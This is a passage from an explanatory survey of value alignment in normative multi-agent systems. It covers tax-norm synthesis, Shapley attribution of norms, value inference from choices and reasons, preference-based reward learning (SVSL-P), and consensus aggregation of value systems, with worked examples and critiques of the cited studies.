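Both selection methods take the link between a norm and a value as given. Montes and Sierra argue that this link should instead depend on evidence about what happens under the norm. They build on *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021), in which a norm is a change in the states that some actions lead to. Under a 20% income tax, for example, a person who receives a salary gains only 80% of it.

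In this first version, a preference $Prf^{\alpha}_v(s,s')$ between −1 and 1 measures how much agent *α* prefers state *s′* to state *s* with respect to value *v*. The alignment of a norm is the average preference over all the steps that can occur under it. There are usually too many possible paths to check, so a program samples *x* paths of *l* steps each:

$$Algn^{\alpha}_{n,v}=\frac{1}{x\,l}\sum_{p}\sum_{d=1}^{l}Prf^{\alpha}_v\big(p_I[d],\,p_F[d]\big)$$

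where $p_I[d]$ and $p_F[d]$ are the states before and after step *d* of path *p*. Montes and Sierra simplify this by scoring only the final state:

$$Algn_{N,v}=\mathbb{E}\big[f_v(out(P_N))\big]$$

Here $P_N$ is a random path under the normative system *N*, *out* returns its last state, and $f_v$ scores that state from −1 to 1. Alignment is the expected score of the state a society ends up in. A policy that causes nine years of hardship and a recovery in the tenth scores as well as one that reaches the same final state without the hardship. Montes and Sierra mention using the average or lowest score along the path instead.

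For economic equality, they use the Gini index *G*, and set the score to 1 − 2*G*:

$$G=\frac{\sum_{i,j}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Suppose three people have wealth of 1, 2 and 9. The average is 4. The differences between pairs are 1, 7 and 8, and the formula includes each twice, for a total of 32. The index is 32 / (2 × 9 × 4) = 0.44, and the equality score is 0.11.

A 50% tax leaves them with 0.5, 1 and 4.5 and raises 6. If everyone receives an equal share of 2, they have 2.5, 3 and 6.5. The differences now add up to 16, so the index falls to 0.22 and the score rises to 0.56. The reduction in inequality comes entirely from the equal sharing. The tax alone would have left the index at 0.44, because halving everyone's wealth keeps the proportions the same. In general, a flat tax at rate *t* with equal sharing multiplies the index by 1 − *t*. A program that maximized only this score would therefore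 choose a tax of 100%.

### The tax model

Montes and Sierra tested their method on a simulated society of 200 agents with starting wealth between 0 and 100. In each round, the agents pay tax into a fund, the fund grows by 5%, and the government divides all of it among them. Ten agents always try to evade the tax. The program sets four norms: the tax rate for each of five wealth groups, each group's share of the fund, the probability of catching an evader (at most 50%), and the fine.

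The model has two values, equality and fairness. Equality is 1 − 2*G*, as in the small case. Fairness here means that evaders should end up poor. Its score rises from −1, if no evader is in the poorest group at the end, to 1, if all of them are.

The program searches with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 100 random normative systems and estimates the alignment of each from 500 simulated runs of ten rounds. It then draws systems in pairs, keeps the better of each pair as a parent, and blends the parents' numbers to create the next generation. The five best systems always survive. The next table shows the results, with tax rates listed from poorest group to richest.

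| Norms chosen for | Tax rates (%) | Caught (%) | Fine (%) | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 44 | 61 | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 45 | 56 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Both scores multiplied | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 31 | 77 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| The lower of the two scores | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 45 | 85 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

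An equality score of 0.95 corresponds to a Gini index of only 0.025, but under the norms that produced this score, most evaders became the richest members of the society. The fairness norms put about 96% of evaders in the poorest group, mainly by heavily taxing the upper groups, where undetected evaders end up, and by sending 42% of the fund to the middle group. This also made many honest agents poorer.

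The exact rates are not very meaningful, because the search stops as soon as it finds a system that scores above 0.9. The first two systems are therefore good but not necessarily the best. Nothing suggests that the second-poorest group should pay more than the middle one for the sake of equality.

### Which norm does the work?

To find out how much each norm contributes, Montes and Sierra borrow the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Here the norms are the team and alignment is the prize:

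$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{N'\subseteq N\setminus\{n_i\}}\frac{|N'|!\,(|N|-|N'|-1)!}{|N|!}\Big(Algn_{N'\cup\{n_i\},v}-Algn_{N',v}\Big)$$

The Shapley value of a norm is the average rise in alignment from switching it on, taken over all 24 orders in which the four norms can be switched on one at a time. A program switches a norm off by replacing the norm's parameters with neutral ones, which here means no tax, equal shares of the fund, no detection and no fine. The four Shapley values add up to the total improvement in alignment over having no norms.

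For equality, the Shapley values are 0.50 for the tax rates, 0.07 for detection, 0.03 for the sharing rule and 0.01 for the fine. They add up to 0.61, the rise from 0.34 to 0.95. For fairness, the values are 0.46 for detection, 0.45 for the sharing rule, 0.42 for the fine and 0.19 for the tax rates.

Montes and Sierra conclude from the first set of figures that inequality shrinks when the government collects the taxes, before it pays the money back. The small case and their own tax rates suggest that it shrinks mainly when the money is returned. The average members of the five groups start with about 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which gives an inequality index of 0.320. The first round of taxes under the equality norms lowers the index only to 0.315, and returning the money lowers it to 0.21. Sharing has a Shapley value of almost zero because its neutral setting is already an equal split, so the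 value measures only the effect of small departures from that split. A norm's Shapley value therefore depends heavily on which setting is treated as having no norm.

The last two columns of the tax table show how compatible the values are. Montes and Sierra call a set of values compatible to degree *d* under a normative system if the system's alignment with every value is at least *d*. The degree is −0.28 under the equality norms, which harmed fairness, and 0.60 under the fairness norms, which also helped equality. A search that maximised the lower of the two alignment scores reached 0.74.

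Multiplying the scores reached 0.71 with much more fairness, so Montes and Sierra concede that maximising compatibility brought little improvement. But the product can rise when a society becomes less equal. Montes and Sierra make it negative when both scores are negative, so that two failures do not count as a success. If fairness is −0.28, lowering equality from 0.95 to −0.28 then raises the combined score from −0.27 to −0.08. Using the lower of the two scores avoids this and is the safer choice.

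### Would people behave like the simulated agents?

In the tax model, evaders always evade and everyone else always pays. Montes and Sierra left out the agents' reasoning to keep the example simple, but they expect the best norms to depend on how a society's members reason.

Under the fairness norms, the government catches an evader 45% of the time and can take no more than the evader owns. Evasion therefore costs an agent at most 45% of its wealth per round on average, while paying costs the two richest groups 72% and 66%. Members of those groups would do better to evade if they could choose. If all 80 of them did, at most half could end up in the poorest group, which has 40 members, so the fairness score could not exceed 0. The norms chosen for the product of the two scores are even more vulnerable to evasion. Under them, evasion costs at most 31%, while every group except the poorest pays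 between 56% and 79%.

A change in behaviour can also make a harmful norm look better. If the person with 9 in the small case moves away because of the tax, the other two end up with 1.25 and 1.75 instead of 2.5 and 3. Yet the Gini index falls to 0.08, and the equality score rises from 0.56 to 0.83.

The method allows for agents that reason, so this is a weakness of the example and not of the definition of alignment. But any practical use would need a good model of how people respond. Optimisation makes errors in that model more dangerous, because the search will favour a normative system whose high score depends on an error. At a minimum, designers should check whether people would gain by breaking the norms the search selects.

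### Several values and several judges

A single combined score hides the trade-offs between values. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, treat each value as a separate objective. Their search returns a set of normative systems in which any system that does better than another on one value does worse on some other value. The four systems that Montes and Sierra found would all belong in such a set, since each step towards more fairness reduces equality.

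The agents then vote on which system to adopt. Riad and colleagues applied this to adapted tax models with two and five values, in which members of a wealth group have the same values and one group has none. Each agent puts most of its weight, such as 0.8, on one preferred norm parameter and votes for the system with the highest weighted total, so the agents vote on the norms rather than their effects. An agent that wants evaders punished might vote for the highest fine, but in Montes and Sierra's results, the system with an 85% fine was less fair than the one with a 56% fine. Voting on the predicted scores would make more sense.

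It remains to be settled who judges the result. Sierra and colleagues define alignment for a norm, a value and a particular agent, because preferences differ. An agent that knows another's preferences can therefore work out how well a norm accords with that agent's values. In the small case, if each person cares only about their own wealth, the 50% tax is good for two of them, who gain 1.5 and 1, and bad for the third, who loses 2.5. A majority would support the tax, and a judge who valued equality would strongly approve, but the tax is neutral when judged by the average change in wealth, which is zero.

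Montes and Sierra (2021) presented an earlier version of the tax model in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*. They acknowledged that they had replaced these individual judgements with the view of an external examiner, such as a tax authority. This is reasonable for a government with a stated target, but it means that the agents in the model do not judge whether the norms are fair.

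### Poverty and discrimination in Barcelona

A simulation presented at AAMAS 2024 came closer to real policy. It concerned "aporophobia", a word the philosopher Adela Cortina coined in 2017 for the rejection and fear of poor people. *An Agent-Based Model for Poverty and Discrimination Policy-Making* (2023) had set out the hypothesis that such discrimination makes poverty harder to reduce, though its authors knew of no study that had unequivocally shown this. Aguilera, Montes and colleagues (2024) then built the model and ran it for Barcelona in *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?*

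The simulated citizens have ages, incomes, rents and home districts drawn from real data, and each is employed, unemployed, retired or homeless. Unlike the agents in the tax model, they decide what to do. Each has needs, such as food, shelter and friendship, whose satisfaction falls over time, much like the care robot's values. At every step, an agent chooses the action

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\sum_{c}Imp(c)\sum_{n\in c}Sat(n,a)\,\big(1-NSL_t(n)\big)$$

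*NSL* is the current satisfaction of need *n*, from 0 to 1, so the need's urgency is one minus *NSL*. *Sat* is how much the agent expects the action to satisfy the need, and *Imp* is the importance of the category *c* that the need belongs to. If satisfaction is 0.2 for food and 0.7 for friendship, their urgencies are 0.8 and 0.3. An agent that considers both equally important will go shopping if it can afford the food.

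The norms are real policies that Barcelona's residents live under or that parliament was debating. With help from charities, the researchers tagged each one as discriminatory or not. The non-discriminatory policies include unemployment benefit, a minimum income for people with no money, and housing for homeless people. They tagged a fine for sleeping on the street or committing a minor crime as discriminatory. Aguilera and colleagues report that the simulation provides evidence of a link between discrimination against the poor and greater wealth inequality.

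This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The minimum income gives 735 a month to people who have nothing, while the fine takes money from people who sleep on the street. The first should therefore reduce inequality and the second increase it, even if attitudes to the poor had no effect. A better test would compare policies that transfer the same amount of money and differ only in how they treat the recipients.

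The citizens' behaviour is also less realistic than their profiles. The researchers chose how much each action satisfies each need, and adjusted the agents' settings in preliminary runs after looking at the agents' actions and the trends in wealth, which is also what the experiment measures. Before relying on such a model, a city should check whether the model reproduces the known effects of a past policy that wasn't used to set it up.

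### When values and norms both change

All these methods choose norms for fixed values. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying how norms and values change together. In this paper, a sociotechnical system is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms agree with its members' values, so that people can follow the norms and act on their values at the same time.

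In their model, each person and the agent that acts for them form an "actor". Each actor has value preferences and belongs to an organisation with norms. The actor looks for a way of behaving that satisfies both its preferences and the norms. If it repeatedly fails to find one, the organisation can revise its norms, or the actor can reflect on its values, which may change their order or make the actor aware of a preference it had not noticed.

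Several kinds of misalignment can disturb the equilibrium. During a pandemic, a person might get vaccinated even though doing so violates their religious principles, or a vaccination requirement might conflict with someone's values. A norm can also be out of date, as when a vaccination requirement remains after the pandemic ends, or most people may ignore it, as passengers might ignore a strict mask rule. Ajmeri and colleagues identify six challenges in detecting and correcting such problems.

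| Challenge | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Common representation | A way to compare norms, which are usually explicit, with values, which researchers often have to infer from behaviour |
| Alignment metrics | Measures that distinguish people who agree with a norm from people who only fear the penalty |
| Tipping points | Methods to predict when growing misalignment will cause sudden change |
| Timescales | Models of how fast norms and values can adapt without losing touch with events or causing instability |
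| Norm revision | Procedures that revise norms because they conflict with values, and not only because people disobey them |
| Value reflection | Ways for actors to recognise when they should reconsider their values |

They describe two tipping points. At the first, a shift in values forces a change in norms. For example, people might stop following an organisation's norms because they no longer trust it to protect something they care about, such as security. At the second, norms cause a lasting change in values, as when people adopt a successful norm so thoroughly that it changes what they want. The authors suggest using simulations to estimate where these thresholds lie, and suspending or adjusting norms before a collapse. They have not yet run any, and the results would again depend on how realistically the agents respond to norms and penalties.

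Equilibrium is also an incomplete goal, because people can come to accept an unjust norm. Ajmeri and colleagues partly allow for this by considering a state close to equilibrium sufficient, noting that disobedience can be desirable, and wanting value reflection to respect people's autonomy. But an organisation could still improve its alignment score by persuading its members to want what its norms already require. A useful metric would therefore have to record which had changed, the norms or the values.

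## How can an agent find out what people value?

The methods for choosing actions and norms all begin with values that somebody has supplied. Frank's agent could protect Harold's privacy because the researchers had given that value a weight of 4. An agent in the real world would have to find out the weight for itself. It could ask people, but Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) warn in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* that questionnaires often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that don't reflect how people behave.

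Value inference has three tasks: identification (finding the relevant values), estimation (working out how each person ranks them) and aggregation (combining the rankings). The evidence is what people do and how they justify it.

Liscio and colleagues argue that a program can't complete these tasks from such data alone. People seldom think explicitly about their values, so a choice may not reveal the value behind it. A family with solar panels may care about the climate, its energy bills, or both. Many people can say what they value only when they face a concrete case, and their answer may depend on the case. Someone who usually puts freedom before safety may put safety first during a pandemic. Agents therefore have to help people reflect on their values and discuss them with others, and then revise the estimates.

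Suppose citizens debate pandemic rules on an online platform, and one of them, Amber, seems to have very different values from the rest. Her agent considers three explanations: the list of values may lack something she cares about, the agent may have misread her behaviour, or the method for combining rankings may need adjusting. The agent can show Amber what it inferred and ask, for example, why she voted for a proposal. This gives her a chance to correct mistakes, though her values may still turn out to be unusual. The paper reports no experiment.

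Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that the framework also doesn't cover learning a value's grounding. An agent may know that Amber ranks fairness first but not know which rules she would consider fair.

### Finding the relevant values

Axies, a method presented at AAMAS in 2021, produces a list of values for one context instead of using a general list such as Schwartz's. A 2022 article in the community's journal compared the two kinds of list. In Axies, a small group of experts identifies the values in what stakeholders wrote during a deliberation. Liscio and colleagues, some of whom developed Axies, concede that this involves the stakeholders only passively. They want a representative group of stakeholders to help draw up the list and update it over time.

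Participants in a survey about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân gave reasons for their choices. Four annotators read these reasons and agreed on 18 context-specific values. The five most common were cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. "Leadership" means that somebody clearly takes charge of sustainable energy, and "nature and landscape" includes objections to spoiling the horizon. These values are more useful to a council deciding where to generate electricity than a general value such as Schwartz's "universalism".

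Readers often disagree about which value a text expresses. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve annotators labelled 1,000 Russian texts with the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values, with two annotators reading each text. The two chose the same value for only 62.4% of the texts. In 95% of cases, at least one of them chose the label that two AI models had agreed on, so many of the disagreements were probably between plausible readings. A program trained on one annotator's labels would still learn that person's reading.

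### Combining choices with reasons

*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) also used the Dutch survey to test a method of estimating individual rankings. It used answers from 1,376 people who each divided 100 points among six policies in spring 2020. Of these, 876 explained at least one of their choices, giving 3,229 written reasons in total.

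The researchers counted a policy as serving a value if at least 20 of the reasons participants gave for it mentioned that value. Each value then received all the points a person gave to the policies serving it. The table shows the calculation for one possible division of points.

| Policy | Points | Cost-effectiveness | Landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
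| Municipality takes the lead | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Residents do it themselves | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Market decides | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy storage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Become a major supplier | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| **Total** | 100 | 100 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 30 |

An estimate based on choices alone would rank cost-effectiveness first for this person and for every other participant. People mentioned cost in connection with all six policies, so cost-effectiveness gets the full 100 points whatever a participant chooses.

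The reasons people write for their choices can correct this. If a person explains their support for a policy by one value, but the ranking based on their choices puts an unmentioned value higher, the method stops counting that policy towards the unmentioned value. Suppose the person in the table gives landscape as their reason for supporting large-scale generation, and leadership as their reason for supporting the market. Cost-effectiveness then loses 50 points and cooperation loses 30. Landscape is now first with 70 points, leadership is second with 60, and cost-effectiveness and cooperation tie at 50.

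Liscio and colleagues give reasons priority based on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. A person who values privacy will consider it when it is at stake, and should therefore mention it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, by contrast, argues that moral choices come from intuition rather than reasoning. If so, a written reason may be a justification the person thought of afterwards. The researchers leave this dispute aside because they want to support deliberation, not model how people make moral decisions.

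The method's correction can only take points away from values. If someone supports energy storage because it encourages cooperation, the competing values lose their points for storage, but cooperation gains none because too few other people made that connection. The method is therefore least accurate for people with unusual reasons, whom an individual estimate should help most.

The researchers compared five methods, plus a combination of three of them. Two evaluators who knew the survey read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values each participant ranked higher. On the pairs where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as the method that used choices alone. Counting how often a participant's reasons mentioned each value did almost as well, so most of the improvement came from using the reasons.

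The evaluators' judgments are weak evidence that the rankings are right. The two evaluators both judged 269 pairs and agreed on only 122 (45%). These pairs were harder than average, because the researchers picked ones on which the methods disagreed. The evaluators also read the same reasons that the best-performing methods used. Nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were accurate, which Liscio and colleagues recognise would be the most effective test.

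The researchers also tried to choose which participants an agent should question first. A language model labelled the values in each reason, and the program selected the people whose choices implied a ranking of values most different from the one implied by their reasons, since these cases were expected to reveal the model's worst mistakes. The researchers simulated the conversations by looking up the annotators' labels. The strategy worked no better than picking people at random, partly because it favoured those who had written very little. If a person's reasons mention no values, all five values tie, and a tie differs greatly from any definite ranking even when the model has made no mistake.

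### Learning what a value means from comparisons

A table linking values to options is practical for six policies but not for a firefighter who may face hundreds of situations. Researchers can instead ask people to compare examples of behaviour and use their answers to train a program to work out a score for each value. An example is usually a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. To learn about safety, the program might show someone two car journeys and ask which was safer.

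The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns scores into the probability that a person will prefer one trajectory to another:

$$P(\tau \succ \tau') = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{e^{R(\tau)}+e^{R(\tau')}}$$

*R*(*τ*) is the sum of the rewards for each step of trajectory *τ*. If two journeys score 3 and 2 for safety, the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will call the first one safer. With scores of 3 and 0, the chance is 95%. The program starts with arbitrary scores from a neural network, compares its predictions with people's answers, and adjusts the network to make those answers more probable. It trains a separate reward for each value.

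Knowing which trajectory is better for each value may not be enough to find weights that explain a person's preferences. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* gives a counterexample, which I have adapted to a choice of trains. A fast train scores 1 for speed and 0 for price, and a cheap train scores 0 for speed and 1 for price. A traveller likes the fast train best, then the cheap train, then a third train. Whether the third train scores 0.3 on both values or 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for price, the order of the trains on each value is the same. With the first pair of scores, weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for price explain the traveller's ranking. With the second pair, no weights can explain it, because preferring the fast train to the cheap one requires a higher weight for speed, while preferring the cheap train to the third requires a higher weight for price.

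One solution is to ask people how much better one trajectory is than another. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests that people could rate each trajectory on a scale. The same formula would then convert ratings of 5 and 3 into a preference of 0.88. The paper tests the idea in a simulated high-rise fire, adapted from earlier work, with two values. Professionalism means following good firefighting practice, such as preparing equipment before fighting the fire. Proximity means saving as many lives as possible, whatever the danger. Evacuating people always serves proximity, but it may be unprofessional if the fire is intense and the firefighter knows little about the building.

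From 10,000 comparisons, the program learned rewards that ordered at least 98% of new pairs correctly, whatever weights the researchers gave the two values. In a second test, on part of Shanghai's road network, 7,000 comparisons were enough to reach 100%. The road test was easier because each value depended directly on one feature of a road, such as fuel use. In theory, four well-chosen routes would have been enough. In both tests, a formula made the comparisons and gave exact degrees of preference. Real people would tire long before 7,000 comparisons, and their ratings would be less consistent.

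The work with doctors at Hospital del Mar applies a similar idea to real experts. The doctors' judgements on the four principles of medical ethics are more structured than a comparison of two trajectories. An algorithm fits formulas to these judgements, and a doctor can read the formulas, which isn't possible with a neural network. The project's 2025 paper describes the study's design, and I know of no results since.

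Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues nevertheless cite this study when they name medicine as a field where people nearly agree on what values mean. A study design can't establish that claim, but the doctors' answers could test it by showing whether two doctors looking at the same case agree on what respects a patient's autonomy.

### Learning one person's weights

Once a program has a reward for each value, it can estimate how much each value matters to a particular person. The usual assumption is that the person's overall reward is a weighted sum:

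$$R_j(s,a)=\sum_{i} w_{j,i}\,R_{v_i}(s,a)$$

Here $w_{j,i}$ is the weight that person *j* gives to value *i*. Suppose a route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability, the city route totals −5.6 and the highway −5.4, so the driver prefers the highway.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's weights from their behaviour. The program starts with initial weights, calculates how a person with those weights would act, and compares this with how often the real person took each action in each state. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats.

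In the fire simulation, this method recovered the weights almost perfectly. For an agent with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, the program learned 0.201 and 0.800. But the program had unusually good data, because it could read the agents' exact policies instead of inferring their habits from a sample of their behaviour. The simulated firefighters also chose their actions by the same formula that the program assumed.

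On the Shanghai roads, the program copied the drivers' routes perfectly but was often wrong about how much weight the drivers gave each value. The table lists the weights for sustainability, comfort and efficiency, in that order.

| True weights | Learned weights | Preferences between routes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
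| 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.29, 0.67, 0.05 | 99.6% |

The errors arise because faster roads also tend to save fuel. A driver who cares about time and one who cares about fuel often take the same road, so an agent can't tell from their routes which value matters to them. The errors are harmless while the roads stay the same. But if a new traffic scheme made the fastest roads the most wasteful, an agent with the first set of learned weights might choose a slower route to save fuel for a driver who doesn't care about fuel. It would also give the driver a false explanation of their values.

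### Learning the value systems of groups

Learning separate weights for everyone requires a lot of data from each person. If many people have similar priorities, a program can group them and learn one set of weights for each group. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* tried this with 388 Swiss travellers, who each made nine choices between two train routes. The values were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

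With one set of weights for everyone, the program matched 80.7% of the choices. With three groups, it matched 84.5%.

| Group | Travellers | Time weight | Cost weight | Comfort weight | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The groups are plausible. The program had no information about the purpose of anyone's trip, yet business travellers made up 23% of the time group but only 9% of the whole sample, and people going shopping were twice as common in the cost group as overall.

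The comfort weights are harder to interpret. The travellers never said which routes were comfortable, so the researchers assumed that a route is more comfortable if it has fewer changes and more frequent trains. In 28% of cases, one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, and the program was free to treat either as more comfortable. When it had to use one set of weights for everyone, it gave comfort 99% of the weight. The researchers suspect that it exploited this freedom, in which case "comfort" partly means whatever best predicts people's choices.

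A model that ignored values matched 96.4% of the choices. Memorisation may explain some of the difference, since every traveller judged different trips. But the difference also suggests that three values with fixed weights leave out much of what people considered.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended this method to step-by-step decisions with an algorithm called SVSL-P. It learns the meaning of each value, the groups, their weights and a policy for each group:

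1. **Make a first guess.** The program uses an initial set of comparisons to learn a reward for each value and to sort the agents into groups.
2. **Explore.** It acts in the simulated environment with the current weights of one of the groups, and stores the resulting trajectories.
3. **Ask.** At regular intervals, it shows pairs of these trajectories to some randomly chosen agents. They say which trajectory serves each value better and which they prefer overall.
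4. **Regroup.** It moves each agent to the group whose weights best predict that agent's preferences.
5. **Update the rewards and weights.** It adjusts both to fit the answers, giving priority to the answers about single values. This is meant to stop a reward labelled "safety" from turning into a general measure of what people like.
6. **Improve the policy.** It trains one policy that takes weights as an input, so the same policy can act for any group.

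The program repeats steps 2 to 6 until it runs out of training time. To decide how many groups to use, it tries to keep this ratio low:

$$\Gamma=\frac{1-\text{representativeness}}{1+\text{conciseness}}$$

Representativeness is the share of the agents' preferences that their group's weights predict correctly. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. The ratio therefore favours accurate groups that differ from each other.

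### Simulated firefighters and drivers

The researchers tested SVSL-P on two simulated societies. The first had 15 firefighters with five value systems, in a simpler version of the high-rise fire with 400 states and 5 actions. The second had 28 drivers with 14 value systems based on achievement (reaching the destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumpy roads). They compared SVSL-P with the earlier grouping method, SVSL, which uses no new questions during training, and with PbMORL, which uses questions but does not learn groups, so they assigned its agents to groups afterwards.

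The table gives average accuracy over 10 runs on comparisons the programs had not seen. The row for a single value shows how well each program learned what that value means.

| | SVSL | PbMORL | SVSL-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firefighters: overall preferences** | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.968 |
| Professionalism | 0.860 | 0.863 | 0.967 |
| Proximity | 0.858 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| **Drivers: overall preferences** | 0.771 | 0.890 | 0.908 |
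| Achievement | 0.775 | 0.884 | 0.886 |
| Safety | 0.682 | 0.750 | 0.883 |
| Comfort | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.748 |

SVSL-P was the most accurate on every measure. Its advantage in predicting the drivers' overall preferences was small, but it learned the meaning of safety much better than PbMORL did. It was still wrong about comfort in a quarter of the comparisons, so a driver who cared mainly about comfort could not rely on it.

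A program can predict people's preferences accurately without finding the right value systems. SVSL always sorted the firefighters into two groups instead of five, but still predicted 91.5% of their preferences. This is possible because people with different priorities agree about most comparisons. For example, almost everyone prefers a competent rescue to random behaviour. SVSL-P found four or five groups of firefighters, close to the correct five, but only four to six groups of drivers, who had 14 value systems.

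An agent that accurately predicts which options people prefer may still behave badly. SVSL predicted the firefighters' preferences almost as well as PbMORL did, but the policies trained on its rewards were incompetent in both environments. Its rewards worked for the trajectories in its data but not for the new situations that the policies led to. This is good evidence for asking questions during training, as SVSL-P and PbMORL do. SVSL-P's policies came close to the best available, but fewer than half of those for the firefighter groups were among the best.

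These tests used simulated agents instead of people, and the agents answered far more questions than most people would. Each firefighter had supplied 300 judgements and each driver 400 before the program began collecting new ones. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that training would have to use fewer questions in real applications. SVSL-P does require less than PbMORL, because agents answer only from the point of view of their own value system, whereas PbMORL needs answers from the point of view of many possible ones.

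The algorithm also assumes that everyone nearly agrees on what each value means and disagrees only about how much it matters. The two uHelp communities would violate this assumption. If single parents and volunteers for older people both compared examples of fairness, the algorithm would have to fit a single reward to two conflicting ideas of fairness, and might learn a reward that neither community accepts. The designer would at least be able to notice the problem from the low accuracy on fairness, and it would then be better to treat "give and take" and "division of labour" as separate values.

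### When behaviour is not rational

Learning weights from behaviour requires an assumption about how well people pursue what they value. The methods above assume that people choose what serves their values best, perhaps with some random mistakes. People's mistakes are often systematic, however, and a program can easily misinterpret them as values.

The two routes illustrate this. Let *w* be the weight of efficiency and 1 − *w* the weight of sustainability. The city route is 0.3 better for efficiency and 0.8 worse for sustainability, so a rational driver takes it only if

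$$0.3\,w > 0.8\,(1-w), \quad\text{that is,}\quad w > 0.73$$

If a driver takes the city route every day, the program concludes that they value efficiency almost three times as much as sustainability, or more. But perhaps the driver doesn't realise how much fuel a car burns in traffic and thinks both routes use the same amount. The city route would then look better to them even if *w* were only 0.1. More data about the same daily choice won't help, because both explanations predict it equally well.

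Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong argued in 2018 that it is infeasible to infer both a person's values and their degree of rationality from behaviour alone. A program needs a further assumption, such as a model of how the person thinks. If the model includes drivers' tendency to underestimate fuel use in traffic, the program can correct for it, but somebody has to supply the model, and it may be wrong.

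Rational behaviour also leaves some preferences hidden. If a person always picks the best of three options, their choices never show which of the other two they prefer. Comparisons help because a program can ask about any pair. But comparisons don't remove systematic mistakes, since the driver who is wrong about fuel would also give wrong answers about which trip was more sustainable. The tests of SVSL-P did not examine this problem, because the agents judged even the random trajectories by their true weights.

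Asking for reasons is more promising. If the driver says that the city route is shorter and so must save fuel, an agent can identify the mistaken belief, correct it and see whether the driver changes route. If the driver keeps taking the city route, the agent has better grounds for giving efficiency a high weight, although the reason could still be habit. Liscio and colleagues suggest combining analysis of such explanations with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person gives the program feedback as it learns.

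## How are conflicting value systems combined?

After a program estimates each person's value system, it may still need a single value system for the group. A council can adopt only one energy policy, and methods for choosing norms need one set of priorities. If residents disagree about how much landscape matters compared with cost, the designer has to decide how to combine their priorities. A compromise close to the majority may be far from what a few people want, and moving it towards them takes it further from everyone else.

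### One compromise for everyone

*Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) makes this choice adjustable. It represents a value system as two sets of numbers. The first scores how praiseworthy each action is for each value, as in the method for rating norms. The second compares pairs of values on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference. For example, someone's preference for environmental protection over economic development might be 0.75.

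The method combines each set separately. It looks for the consensus numbers that minimise the distance

$$U_p=\Big[\sum_i w_i\sum_k |x_{i,k}-x_{S,k}|^p\Big]^{1/p}$$

Here $x_{i,k}$ is person *i*'s answer to item *k*, $x_{S,k}$ is the consensus on that item, and $w_i$ is the person's influence. The designer chooses $p \ge 1$, and a higher *p* makes large disagreements count more.

Suppose three people with equal influence give a value weights of 0, 0 and 0.9.

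| *p* | Consensus | Gap for each of the first two | Gap for the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| ∞ | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With *p* = 1, the method minimises the sum of the gaps. Raising the consensus from 0 to 0.1 would move it 0.1 closer to one person and 0.1 further from two, so it stays at 0, the median. With *p* = 2, it minimises the sum of the squared gaps, which gives the mean. As *p* approaches infinity, only the largest gap matters, and the consensus moves to the midpoint between the two extremes. Lera-Leri and colleagues call the first setting utilitarian and the last egalitarian, and associate the last with Rawls's concern for the worst-off.

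### One exaggerated answer

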